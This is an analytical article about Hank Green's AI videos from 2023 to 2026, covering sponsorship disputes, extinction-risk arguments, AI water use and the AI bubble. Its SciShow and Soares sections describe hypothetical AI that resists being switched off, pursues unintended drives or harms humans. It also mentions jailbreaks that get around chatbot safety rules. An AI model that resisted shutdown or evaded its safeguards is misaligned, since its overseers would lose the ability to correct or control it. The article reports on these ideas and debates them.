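# Hank Green's YouTube videos on AI progress and risk, 2023 to 2026

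## Green's channels and his first AI videos, 2023 to mid-2025

Hank Green is an American science communicator who has made YouTube videos since 2007, when he and his brother, the novelist John Green, started the channel vlogbrothers. He usually talks about science, education and whatever is on his mind that week. He began covering AI in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

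Green's AI videos appear on three channels. On vlogbrothers, he and his brother take turns, with Hank usually posting on Fridays, and most videos are one person talking to a camera for four to ten minutes. His personal channel, hankschannel, has longer monologues and interviews. In The Verge's *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos* (2026), he said the channel is "just me" and earns enough to live on. SciShow is a scripted science show with several hosts, made by the brothers' educational video company, Complexly, which has separate editorial, production and art departments. The episode database TheTVDB lists 374 SciShow videos for 2023 and 249 for 2024.

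In August 2026, SciShow had almost 8.5 million subscribers, vlogbrothers more than 4 million and Green's personal channel more than 3 million, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026). Crash Course, Complexly's series of free courses for students, had over 17 million. Many people subscribe to more than one of these channels, so adding the figures together would count them more than once.

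Green gives his own opinions in vlogbrothers videos, though they are often provisional. A staff writes SciShow's scripts, and Green has not run that staff for some years; Julie Walsh Smith is Complexly's chief executive. A line in a SciShow episode is therefore weaker evidence of what Green believes, even when he hosts the episode.

### How Complexly pays for its videos

The brothers launched Complexly in 2012 as EcoGeek LLC, according to Mashable. YouTube passes on 55 percent of a video's advertising revenue, which can support one person with a camera but not Complexly's staff of about 80. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, YouTube advertising brings in about a tenth of Complexly's revenue, and monthly pledges on the crowdfunding site Patreon bring in another tenth. The rest includes $4.8 million from philanthropic funders in 2025, brand deals with companies, and sales of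 silver Crash Course coins, which can cost fans thousands of dollars. Arizona State University and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute also underwrite particular Crash Course projects.

Complexly became a nonprofit in January 2026, and Green announced the change on 4 February in a vlogbrothers video called "We Just Sold Our Company for $0". Hank and his brother John gave up their equity. John became "founder emeritus", and Hank joined the board and continued to host some shows.

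Green gave The Verge two main reasons for making Complexly a nonprofit. First, a normal company with a brand that teachers already use would face pressure to put its videos behind a subscription or sell itself to an educational technology firm. Green wanted an ownership structure that would prevent this even after he and his brother had left. The brothers had met possible buyers, who lost interest when they heard that no videos, old or new, could go behind a paywall. Second, donors were already treating Complexly as a charity. Foundations that normally fund only nonprofits were making exceptions for it, and they signalled that they would give more if it became one. Tubefilter's *Hank and John Green are cultivating trust by turning their production company* (2026) adds that donations are now tax-deductible.

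Nonprofit status removes the owner's interest in a sale but not the interests of funders, some of which involve AI. YouTube, whose parent company Google builds AI models, is among the nonprofit's leading initial supporters. Green said in the same interview that people with more money than they need, including early employees of OpenAI and Meta, should give some of it to educational video. He had publicly criticised YouTube for training AI on creators' videos under licence terms that few of them had noticed, which is at least one sign that such ties have not kept him quiet. He got "basically radio silence" in reply.

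### Language models, alignment and extinction risk

A *large language model* is an AI system that learns to predict text. Complexly built a toy version in a 2019 Crash Course episode, *Make an AI sound like a YouTuber (LAB)*. The presenters collected transcripts of vlogbrothers videos and trained a small neural network on them to turn a one-word prompt into a sentence in John Green's style. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word more likely next time. The models behind ChatGPT are trained this way on an enormous amount of text, then trained further to become assistants that answer questions. The finished model is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run or retrain it.

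*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. It is hard because engineers reward outputs that look good rather than writing out a model's goals, so the model may learn something that earned reward in training but that nobody wanted. *Superintelligence* means AI that is much more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Several companies say they are trying to build it.

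*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. The usual argument is that if someone builds a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, it may pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and people may be unable to stop it. Some sceptics doubt that language models lead to superintelligence at all, and others doubt that a very capable system would have goals of its own. The Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that prominent researchers and heads of AI companies signed in 2023, lists the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

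### "The Coming AI Invasion"

That vocabulary doesn't seem to have been central to Green's first notable AI video, *The Coming AI Invasion* (2023). TheTVDB lists it as four minutes long and dates it to 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Nine days earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. In his description of the video, Green wrote that he had always loved looking at things "through the lens of ecology" and that this was "SOME of what I am thinking".

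The fullest account of the argument is Video Highlight's *The Coming AI Invasion*, a machine summary, so its wording may not be Green's. The video starts with Hawaii, where people introduced mongooses to control rats and the mongooses ate native species instead. Green then compares AI to an invasive species. He is concerned with the "counterfeit human", software that can pass for a person, and says some groups have fewer "immunities" against it than others. He offers modern biological control as a better model, in which specialists study a species carefully before they release it against a specific target. According to the summary, change does not come at a steady pace, and the next couple of decades will probably bring rapid change to both society and ecosystems.

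One line in the summary is almost certainly wrong. In it, Green says that OpenAI's GPT-2 had leaked, so anyone could download it and teach it to behave as they liked. OpenAI published GPT-2 openly in 2019, and that year's Crash Course lab linked to a public page where viewers could try it. The rest of the line fits Meta's LLaMA well. LLaMA leaked in March 2023, though Meta had meant to share the weights only with approved researchers. Either Green or the software could have made the mistake.

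The analogy is very good on irreversibility. Mongooses breed without further help from the people who imported them, and nobody has managed to clear them from the Hawaiian islands where they settled. Similarly, once thousands of people hold copies of a model's leaked weights, the company that trained it cannot recall them.

The idea of missing immunities also has a sound basis in ecology. On the podcast Gastropod, the biologist Joe Roman calls invasive species one of the primary drivers of extinction, especially on islands, and the programme describes islands where bird populations fell by more than 90 percent after rats arrived. The birds had no defence because they had evolved without such predators. People may be in a similar position when they first encounter a fluent machine, but they can learn much faster than birds evolve, and Green has since relied on that ability. In the 2026 Verge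 interview, he recalled the yellowish pictures, all with the same lettering, that OpenAI's early image generator produced, and said that after seeing three of them a viewer could recognise the rest.

The comparison is weaker on control, because mongooses have no operator. In March 2023 most people used AI through services that ran on a company's own computers, and the company could alter, restrict or withdraw them at any time. Ecological language can also make a commercial decision look like a natural event. Six weeks after Green's video, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) used almost the same phrase in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* but blamed the makers. According to the essay's subtitle, companies that generate fake people commit "an immoral act of vandalism" and should be liable for it. People had imported Green's mongooses too, but the summary gives no sign that he emphasized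 this.

Biological control is the analogy that fits AI least well. Outside's *The Fine Art of Weaponizing Critters* suggests that practitioners have "now, maybe" worked out how to do it properly, and that some of the famous failures were less bad than their reputation. The modern method is safer because it uses insects with narrow diets. Before a release, scientists test whether a candidate insect will feed on anything except the target weed or pest. Large language models, by contrast, sell because the models can do nearly anything with text, and nobody can list their effects in advance the way an entomologist can list the plants an insect refuses to eat. The general lesson of studying a thing before releasing it still applies to AI, but the success of modern biological control is no assurance that a method for studying AI this way already exists.

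The mongoose story's plainest point, that an introduction can do harm its planners never considered, has lasted best. Green was still making it three years later, when he told The Verge that his biggest worry was that AI would turn out badly in some way people had not predicted. His example was "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot draws a user into delusion. He said "nobody predicted" it, but the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had raised the possibility in a journal editorial in August 2023. Few people outside psychiatry were discussing it, however, and most of the public argument that year was about other things.

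### Fake images and the limits of looking closely

On 12 January 2024 Green returned to the subject of fakes with "How to Detect AI Images (and why it doesn't matter)", also on vlogbrothers. *The Evolving Art of Spotting AI Images* (Deambrosi, 2025), a post on the blog of the image-processing company imgix, is probably the best guide to its argument. Deambrosi does not name the video he is discussing, but the argument he describes closely matches this one. In this account, Green argues that today's methods of catching fakes will probably stop working because the generators also improve, often faster than the detectors. He sees attention as the more serious problem. Nobody counts the fingers in every photograph in a feed, so the question for him is "when and why do we choose to scrutinize things?"

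This is a better argument than the usual list of telltale signs, and evidence from the following year mostly supports it. Deambrosi describes a CBC News test from March 2025 in which only two of five free online detectors consistently judged three images correctly. Experts such as the forensic specialist Hany Farid do better. He looks for irregular noise patterns, parallel lines that fail to converge as they should and shadows that fall the wrong way. But people use these methods only after they become suspicious, and Green's point is about the moment before that. His point also qualifies the confidence he later showed about those yellowish pictures, because a style is easy to recognise after three examples only while it stays the same.

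Green still covered AI only occasionally. In TheTVDB's episode lists, no other vlogbrothers title from the first four months of 2024 mentions AI, and none does between January and 18 July 2025. Titles are only a rough guide to what the videos contain.

### SciShow and Crash Course turn to AI risk

Complexly's shows took up the subject more directly. Stefan Chin, not Green, hosts SciShow's *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*. The exact publication date is uncertain, but the episode was online by October 2025, when it had about 195,000 views. Its thesis is that films have misled people about where the danger lies by showing AI take over once it becomes conscious, even though AI can already influence people's lives in many ways without any inner experience.

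The reasoning behind this is standard in the field. Harm depends on what a system does, and a program can pursue a badly chosen goal without feeling anything. The same reasoning explains why switching a system off might be difficult. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death.

SciShow made the episode in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, and disclosed this in the first line of the video's description. Apart from the episode's list of sources, the only further reading on AI that the description recommends is the institute's website and its post on why people could not simply switch off a dangerous AI. Unlike an ordinary advertiser, the institute has a public position on the question the episode answers. The partnership does not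 make the episode's thesis wrong, and many researchers with no link to the institute would accept it, but it is relevant to assessing the episode. The same issue arose on a larger scale when the campaign group ControlAI became a sponsor in autumn 2025.

"Crash Course Futures of AI", a series from the same company, is broader. Its second episode, *How could AI transform society?*, starts from the idea that AI will get better at "basically everything" and contrasts booming economies and free time with "something a lot darker". The fifth, *How Should AI Be Governed?*, covers governance from laboratories' internal policies to international treaties and discusses whether humanity can cooperate well enough to keep AI under control. In a postscript to both descriptions, the makers say that they used no AI and that every Complexly video is "painstakingly human-made". Green's admission in summer 2026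 that he had relied on generative AI for script writing made that promise look less reliable.

The SciShow episode sets consciousness aside, but Green was still interested in it. Years earlier he had hosted Crash Course's *Artificial Intelligence & Personhood*, which introduced two thought experiments. In the Turing test, a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. John Searle replied with the Chinese Room, in which a man gives perfect answers in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word. In May 2025 Green told a podcast host that he kept trying to make a video called "Will Computers Ever Suffer?" He said the question seemed important to him and the video was not easy to make.

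## The Nate Soares conversation and the SciShow episode, autumn 2025

Green gave extinction risk much more attention in the second half of 2025. An early sign may have been his praise for AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Its first video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", follows a scenario in which AI improves itself until people lose control of it. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) thanks Green for a "massive shoutout". Some of his fans were unhappy about a recommendation of this kind. One started a Reddit thread called "We need to talk about that video Hank endorsed", probably about the AI in Context video, though the thread's title doesn't name it.

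In autumn 2025, Green interviewed Nate Soares, a leading advocate of halting superintelligence, and then hosted a SciShow episode that a campaign group had paid for. The episode drew most of the criticism.

### An hour with Nate Soares

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence. In September 2025 he and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to MIRI (2026), the book reached number seven on the New York Times bestseller list, and The New Yorker and The Guardian named it among the best books of the year.

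Green interviewed Soares for about an hour on his personal channel. The interview probably appeared between the book's publication and the end of October, because fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a critical essay published on 3 December, treats the SciShow episode as a follow-up to the interview. Green later said the interview was unsponsored.

Soares promoted the book on many other programmes that season, and those interviews show the argument he brought to his conversation with Green. It starts with the companies' aim of building AI much more capable than chatbots, which Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast. Because the argument is about the machines that might come next, pointing to a chatbot's silly mistakes doesn't answer it.

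In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares calls current AIs "grown not crafted". Training sets a model's weights automatically, so there is usually no faulty line of code to correct when the model misbehaves.

Soares then argues that training gives an AI drives that nobody chose. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he discussed a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who now drink diet soda and use contraception. Those tastes led to more descendants only in the conditions in which they evolved. Similarly, a model rewarded for helpful answers might come to pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training. Its developers might not notice until the model had new options.

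A much smarter system with such drives would have no reason to keep people alive. Krys Boyd, who interviewed Soares for the Dallas station KERA, said that in his view there was a strong chance such an AI would have "little use for humans". People use land and energy that the system could put to other purposes, and they might try to switch it off or build a rival, so it could have reason to kill them even if it didn't hate them.

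Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Soares says they could not do so with superintelligence because nobody would survive the first serious failure. He also compares alignment with computer security, where a single flaw that the designers missed can defeat a defence. He concludes that governments, including those of the United States and China, should agree to ban research toward superintelligence.

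In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares compares AI development to an aeroplane with no landing gear. Its builders admit that the gear is missing, but they plan to build it during the flight and think they have an 80 percent chance of success. Nobody would board such a plane. The story is effective because listeners need only agree that a one-in-five chance of disaster is far too high, not that disaster is certain. But it assumes that little would be lost by staying on the ground, and people who expect AI to cure diseases would dispute that.

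The first steps of the argument are the strongest. Few researchers deny that training sets a model's weights, or that models pick up habits nobody wanted. It is harder to say how far a system's drives would end up from what people want. Nothing in evolution tested whether humans cared about having descendants, whereas developers constantly test their models and retrain them when they find a fault. Soares can reply that tests on a weak system may reveal little about a strong one that nobody can stop. That worry is reasonable, but it supports a serious chance of catastrophe better than the near certainty in the book's title. Others reject the premise that superintelligence is on its way, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, who was also a guest of Green's.

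The fullest description of Green's part in the conversation comes from a hostile viewer, the essayist at fromjason.xyz, and is not quite consistent. The essayist first complains that Green had no "critical lens at all" and seemed to be "outright gushing", but later says that he "kept asking questions that Nate didn't seem to like" and that Soares did not always have answers. Borrowing the doctors' saying that hoofbeats usually mean horses rather than zebras, the essayist writes that Green kept hearing horses while Soares kept steering him towards zebras. Green sounds warm but unconvinced in this account, which fits his remark the following April that he leaned towards thinking the idea silly.

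### "We've Lost Control of AI"

Viewers of the interview could tell that the claims were Soares's, but on SciShow Green presented a similar worry himself, as the host of a science programme. ControlAI (2025), the British campaign group that paid for the episode, "We've Lost Control of AI", announced the partnership on 31 October and wrote that Green "explains the concerning trends we see in AI".

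The episode opens with a warning of catastrophe. According to the rough notes in fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down*, an early draft of the critical essay, Green says that code can "mimic the agency of a person without us really knowing how". He calls a model a "black box" and "a math mystery". Other parts of the script can be inferred from the sources that Carl Brown, the episode's most persistent critic, listed under his own video. Green quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on how little developers understand their models. He cites OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and an Anthropic safety test involving biological weapons, and he compares AI's development with that of the atomic bomb.

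He then turns to the Statement on AI Risk and finally to ControlAI. The call to action was mild. In a copy on *Silicon Valley Is Losing Control*, an automated page of video listings, the video's description begins "If you find these trends concerning and you want to make a difference" and directs viewers to a ControlAI web page made for SciShow's audience. The page offered tools for contacting politicians.

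The SciShow episode gave ControlAI a far larger audience than it could have reached alone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, the episode had 1.8 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had received just over 8,000 across 2025 and 2026. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, told the paper that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from creators. The figures don't show how many viewers went on to take any action, such as writing to Congress.

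### Who paid, and for what

Brown has worked in software since the 1980s and runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. He attacked the episode in *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* and extended his criticism to the channels Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*. The essayist at fromjason.xyz drew on Brown's work and added his own objections, the most damaging about the sponsorship. An ordinary sponsor gets a minute in the middle of a video that the channel would have made anyway, but with ControlAI, he wrote, "The video itself is the advertisement."

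This is mostly right. ControlAI exists to persuade people of roughly what the episode concludes, and the episode ends by directing viewers to ControlAI. An earlier SciShow episode, made with the Future of Life Institute, had the same problem, but the institute's links mainly led to further reading, while ControlAI's led to a political campaign.

In SciShow's defence, the sponsorship was public. It would matter a great deal if ControlAI had helped write the script, as it did for another channel, Rational Animations. According to *RA x ControlAI video*, the announcement of that partnership, one of the channel's writers worked on the script with Miotti and went through repeated rounds of comments from ControlAI. SciShow may have kept much more control, since it has its own editorial department, but neither side has published the terms.

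A sympathetic reader of *RA x ControlAI video* thought the video would have been better if it had ended with a general overview of what people could do, instead of asking them to support one organisation. The same change would have improved SciShow's episode, because viewers could have accepted the warning without also having to judge a campaign group most of them had never heard of.

### The missing word and the rival statement

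The Statement on AI Risk begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Green left out the word "extinction". As quoted by fromjason.xyz, he says the signatories want "addressing the risk of AI" to be a global priority, then quotes the rest almost exactly. The word was also missing from the video's description, although ControlAI's page used it three times, once in its first sentence.

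The essayist suggests several motives, including embarrassment and a wish to worry viewers just enough to make them click. Nobody outside SciShow knows which is right, if any. The omission made the warning milder, which doesn't fit the complaint that the episode exaggerated the danger. It was still a serious fault, because the missing word named the risk the signatories agreed about. Someone who heard only "the risk of AI" could easily have thought it meant lost jobs or fake videos, and would not have known what the campaign at the end was for.

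Brown also objects that SciShow ignored a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Call says that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and lists dangers such as engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. It doesn't use the word "extinction". Following Brown, the essayist at fromjason.xyz calls the Call the "actual statement" and says that multiple Nobel laureates did not sign the one Green read.

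That charge is wrong. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes in 2024, Hinton in physics and Hassabis in chemistry. Brown's own source list names Hinton as a signatory of both documents. The Global Call also cannot be the original, because its organisers launched it in September 2025, more than two years after the Statement.

Brown's point about numbers is stronger. He lists eleven people as laureates who signed only the Global Call, including the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the journalist Maria Ressa. Three of the eleven are not laureates themselves but held posts in, or wrote for, organisations that won the peace prize. That leaves eight laureates, still many more than two. SciShow could have mentioned both documents in a few seconds.

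Including the second would not have made the episode much less alarming, because its signatories also expect AI to overtake people and warn that humans may struggle to keep control. But it would have added a list of harms that viewers could already see. The 2023 sentence deliberately contains no mechanism, date or policy, because its publisher wanted to establish a consensus about risks from AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts take the risk of extinction seriously, but no evidence that extinction is close or that ControlAI's proposals would prevent it.

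### Whether the warning helps AI companies

Both critics think talk of extinction benefits the industry. Brown said ControlAI seemed to be acting as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". The essayist compares the episode to ghost tours in Savannah, Georgia, which entertain visitors outside mansions whose real history is one of slavery. He argues that stories about godlike machines distract people from the harm AI does now and help large companies win licensing rules that would eliminate their free, open-source competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement, and executives were asking Congress for limited regulation at about the same time.

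The worry about licensing is fair, because a rule that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies, whatever its purpose. The AI safety movement also has ties to AI companies. Anthropic received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most important donors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is himself worried about AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies".

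It is much harder to believe that ControlAI works for the industry, because the group promotes a ban on superintelligence, which the leading companies are trying to build. The companies may once have found the safety movement's warning useful, but by 2026 Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with President Trump had put money into political campaign groups that attack people in the movement as "doomers". After someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of such people.

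The evidence that worry about extinction crowds out other concerns is also weak. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. Politicians may be easier to distract than the public. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy told the paper that money on both sides had polarised the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. This is a better version of the critics' point because it doesn't depend on a secret alliance.

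### The technical claims

Brown called the comparison with the atomic bomb the episode's "biggest lie". The dispute seems to be about speed. According to his sources, nuclear fission was announced in January 1939 and Hiroshima was bombed in August 1945, less than seven years later. AI has been slower, since researchers described the first artificial neural networks in the 1940s and were still a long way from superintelligence eighty years later.

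The answer depends almost entirely on the starting date. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. Neither choice of dates is dishonest, so "lie" is too strong, but the comparison is also poor evidence for SciShow's case because changing the starting date can reverse it. The better objection is that the bomb's designers had a specific device in mind and a theory of how it would work, while nobody has either for superintelligence.

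People also disagree about whether anyone knows how AI works. Amodei's essay supports SciShow's claim that nobody does, and Brown has made a separate video to rebut it. Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "how". Engineers know exactly how a language model calculates its next word, and anyone can learn this from a textbook. But they usually can't explain from its billions of weights why it gave one answer instead of another, or predict what it will do in a new situation. "Nobody knows how it works" is therefore false about the calculation but largely true about the model's behavior. Calling it a "math mystery" blurs this difference. A sentence of explanation would have made the episode more accurate and more interesting.

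Brown's criticism of the biological weapons example is stronger. His source list includes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and he notes that the company had disabled the models' safeguards for the test. Testers do this to find out what a model knows. The result is some evidence of how dangerous the model could be if misused, particularly if someone got around the safeguards, but very little evidence of whether it would disobey its makers. That makes it a bad example of the alignment problem, which SciShow used it to illustrate.

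Brown was right to be careful about the Mathematical Olympiad at the time. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. The company had hired former medallists to mark the answers, and people involved in running the contest criticised it for publicising the result so early. SciShow should have told viewers who did the marking. But the ability was real, and the contest's own markers gave Google DeepMind the same score that summer. The claim about mathematics has held up better than the rest of the episode's evidence.

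### Green's answer

Green doesn't seem to have answered these points one by one. The essayist at fromjason.xyz saw a hint of second thoughts in Green's next video, "Slavery Was Racist", where he says that people he meets at dinners in San Francisco talk constantly about how not to die because "it's the only bad thing they can still imagine happening to them". The remark may be about AI, but it could just as well be about rich people's interest in living longer.

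His clearest response was the statement he gave The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026. He said he wanted viewers to understand an increasingly powerful technology by hearing a variety of views on it, and he pointed to the unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Soares, Senator Bernie Sanders and critics of AI hype. This is a good defence of the Soares conversation, which was one of several. It is a weaker defence of the SciShow episode, which had 1.8 million views and presented only one side of the argument, while the other guests appeared on a different channel.

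## Water, the AI bubble and a list of AI's dangers, late 2025 to spring 2026

In late 2025 Green also made longer videos about parts of the AI boom that viewers could already see, such as new data centres and rising electricity bills. He released "Why is Everyone So Wrong About AI Water Use??" on his personal channel in early December. The sponsor was Ground News, a service that compares news coverage, according to a copy of the video's description posted to a privacy forum (seize, 2025). Unlike ControlAI, Ground News had no obvious stake in the video's conclusions.

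### How much water AI uses

According to *Notes on Hank Green's Video on AI Water Usage*, by a viewer (Smith, 2025), Green begins with two figures that seem incompatible. Sam Altman of OpenAI says that a ChatGPT query uses about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, while other people expect AI to use a trillion litres a year by 2028. Green argues that both could be true, because anyone who measures AI's water use has to decide what to include.

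The most obvious use of water is cooling. Many data centres remove the heat from their computers by evaporating water, which then has to be replaced. Power stations use far more. Many boil water to turn turbines and need still more to cool the steam, and power stations account for about 40 percent of the fresh water that Americans withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells. Most of that water goes back to where it came from, so the total depends heavily on whether it includes all the water withdrawn or only the water lost. Chip factories need smaller amounts of extremely pure water. Training also uses water, and a University of California estimate attributes half of the resources an AI service uses to training. Anyone estimating the water used for a GPT-5 query also has to decide whether to include a share of the water that went into models OpenAI trained and never released.

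Smith writes that Green called Altman's figure a lie because it leaves out training. Calling it a lie seems too harsh. If training is half the total, including it would raise the figure to two fifteenths of a teaspoon, which is still almost nothing. The gap between a few drops and a trillion litres must come mostly from other things, such as power stations, the enormous number of queries and expected growth. Walker, another viewer who took notes, gives a better version of the complaint, that Altman reports on one small part of a business as if it were the whole.

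The most useful part of the video is about why location matters. Water is hard to move, so a data centre in a desert is a different problem from one in the rainy Pacific Northwest. The type of supply matters too. Most data centres currently use treated municipal water, so they compete with homes for the capacity of the local treatment works. A centre that draws from a lake avoids this but still takes from the same watershed, and in some places people already use all the water the watershed can spare. A national or global total is therefore of little use to a town deciding whether to approve a data centre.

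### The comparison with corn

Green still gives a global total, to show scale. Smith records about 260 billion gallons of water a year for AI worldwide and about 20 trillion for corn in the United States alone. Corn therefore uses about 77 times as much water as AI, which Green fairly rounds to 80. Around 40 percent of the corn becomes fuel for cars. An acre of corn takes between 600,000 and a million gallons of water and yields about 500 gallons of ethanol, so each gallon of fuel takes 1,200 to 2,000 gallons of water. Green's figure of 1,500 is within that range.

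The arithmetic is right, but two of the labels look wrong. Smith describes the 260 billion gallons as current use, but it is almost certainly the 2028 forecast of a trillion litres, which is 264 billion gallons. It is also far above the blogger Andy Masley's estimate for all American data centres, most of which served the ordinary internet. He put their use in 2023 at 200 to 250 million gallons a day (quoted in Willison, 2025), or at most about 91 billion gallons a year.

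The other problem makes corn seem to use more water than it does. Smith calls the water behind each gallon of ethanol an "irrigation footprint", but 600,000 gallons would cover an acre 22 inches deep, which is roughly what a corn crop needs in a season from all sources, including rain. Most American corn grows without irrigation, on rain that a town could not have piped to its houses. The mistakes may be Smith's and not Green's. Fortune (2026) reports that Green later admitted relying too heavily on AI as a research aid, but mistakes like these are common without AI.

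Neither problem changes the conclusion much. Masley makes a cleaner comparison, using only irrigated corn, and similarly finds that by 2030 AI's water use will be comparable to a 1 percent increase in irrigated corn.

### What others made of the water video

Masley gave that figure on the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork, according to a machine summary of the episode *Australia Kicks Kids Off Social Media* (2025). He directs Effective Altruism DC, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI's Energy & Water Demands*, and had written a widely read post called "The AI water issue is fake". The Hard Fork episode's show notes recommended both that post and Green's video.

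The podcast discussion largely supported Green. It took up his observation that both sides choose convenient data, with critics emphasising training and companies emphasising how little water a single prompt uses. Masley estimated that a prompt uses between 0.26 and 2 millilitres of water. Altman's figure of a fifteenth of a teaspoon, about 0.33 millilitres, is near the bottom of that range. At 2 millilitres each, an average American would have to send about 8,000 prompts in a day to raise their daily water footprint by 1 percent. Masley considered electricity a much bigger concern, since AI data centres might use 0.5 to 5 percent of the American supply by 2030. Green had also said that the growth in power use was not small. As an environmentalist, Masley worried that people who want AI to advance as fast as possible would use his work to dismiss every environmental objection to AI.

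An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) argues that people can object to AI's water use without getting the amount right. It describes an imaginary machine, the Water Waster 3000, which uses drinking water to spin a wheel connected to nothing, for the pleasure of people who like watching it. Most readers would call this a waste whether the machine used one gallon a day or a thousand. The essay's claim is true, but the thought experiment works because the wheel is useless. Someone who finds AI useful will reject the comparison, and the disagreement will then be about what AI is good for, with water hardly mattering.

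The public response is harder to judge, because people who comment on YouTube are not a representative sample of the public. For the podcast episode *Nobody Asked What the Public Actually Thinks About AI and Water*, the presenter read 2,540 comments on nine popular YouTube videos about the subject and sorted them by hand. He concluded that commenters were right to care about location but wrong about closed-loop cooling, in which a data centre reuses its water. The comment with the most likes, about 13,000, was Green's own correction of a mistake. The mistake may have been about closed-loop cooling, since the presenter mentions the two together. It is encouraging that a correction could be so popular.

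### The circular money

Green ended the water video by worrying that "our entire economy is being wagered by not very many people" on a future he thought unlikely. He also doubted that towns would keep inviting in "giant machines that raise their electricity bills while eating jobs". Events have since supported this doubt. By July 2026, when Bateman and Masley (2026) discussed data centres on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, communities throughout the United States were trying to stop them from being built.

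He makes the financial argument at length in "The State of the AI Industry is Freaking Me Out". The video probably dates from autumn 2025, because it covers a deal that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that September. The main account of the video is a machine summary, Summyt's *The State of the AI Industry is Freaking Me Out*, which needs care because it contains errors. It garbles company names and treats a word puzzle at the end, in which Green sorts words such as "kite" and "robin" into groups, as a metaphor for the AI industry.

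OpenAI was worth about $500 billion on paper but had only about $12 billion in revenue and was losing money. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy Nvidia's chips. Green treats the investment as a 25 percent discount on the chips, paid for in OpenAI shares, which implies purchases of around $400 billion. OpenAI also signed a $300 billion contract with the data centre company Oracle, equal to 25 years of OpenAI's revenue at the time. In smaller circular deals, OpenAI's venture fund invested in companies that bought OpenAI's services, and Nvidia invested in AI companies that bought its chips.

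Green showed these deals in a diagram, which a poster in the forum thread *Tech and AI Geekery* found slightly more complex than the ones another YouTuber had drawn. It may have been the flowchart that Belshaw reproduced in *Ratcheting up the risks of a possible AI bubble* after seeing it many times that autumn. That flowchart shows companies as circles sized by market value and deals as lines between them. Coffeezilla, a YouTuber known for investigating financial scams, later cited Green's video in his survey of opinions about the bubble.

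If Nvidia invests $10 in a customer and the customer spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia can report $10 of sales and its share price may rise, although no money has come from anyone else. The journalist Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, asked how much of the boom was Nvidia's own cash coming back. Such deals can be legal, and Nvidia gets shares that may become valuable, but if OpenAI fails, Nvidia loses as both a supplier and an investor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders that he saw "something very different" from a bubble, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also denied that a bust was beginning. Michigan Public (2025) pointed out that these assurances came from those who had most to gain from the spending.

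As of December 2026, shares tied to AI have fallen sharply since October, but companies are still spending heavily on chips and data centres, so the boom is not over.

### "This is Going to be Very Messy"

Green brought most of his worries about AI together in a long video called "This is Going to be Very Messy", which Daniliants summarizes in *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*. Green sorts the harms by when they arrive. Some are already here, including floods of low-quality AI content, biased algorithms, the use of artists' work without permission, and tricks that get chatbots to ignore their safety rules. Soon, the AI bubble may burst, and people may find it much harder to agree on what is true. School and job credentials may mean less once AI can do the work that earned them, and models may get worse as they train on other models' output. The more distant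 harms are autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, the decline of people's thinking skills, and superintelligence.

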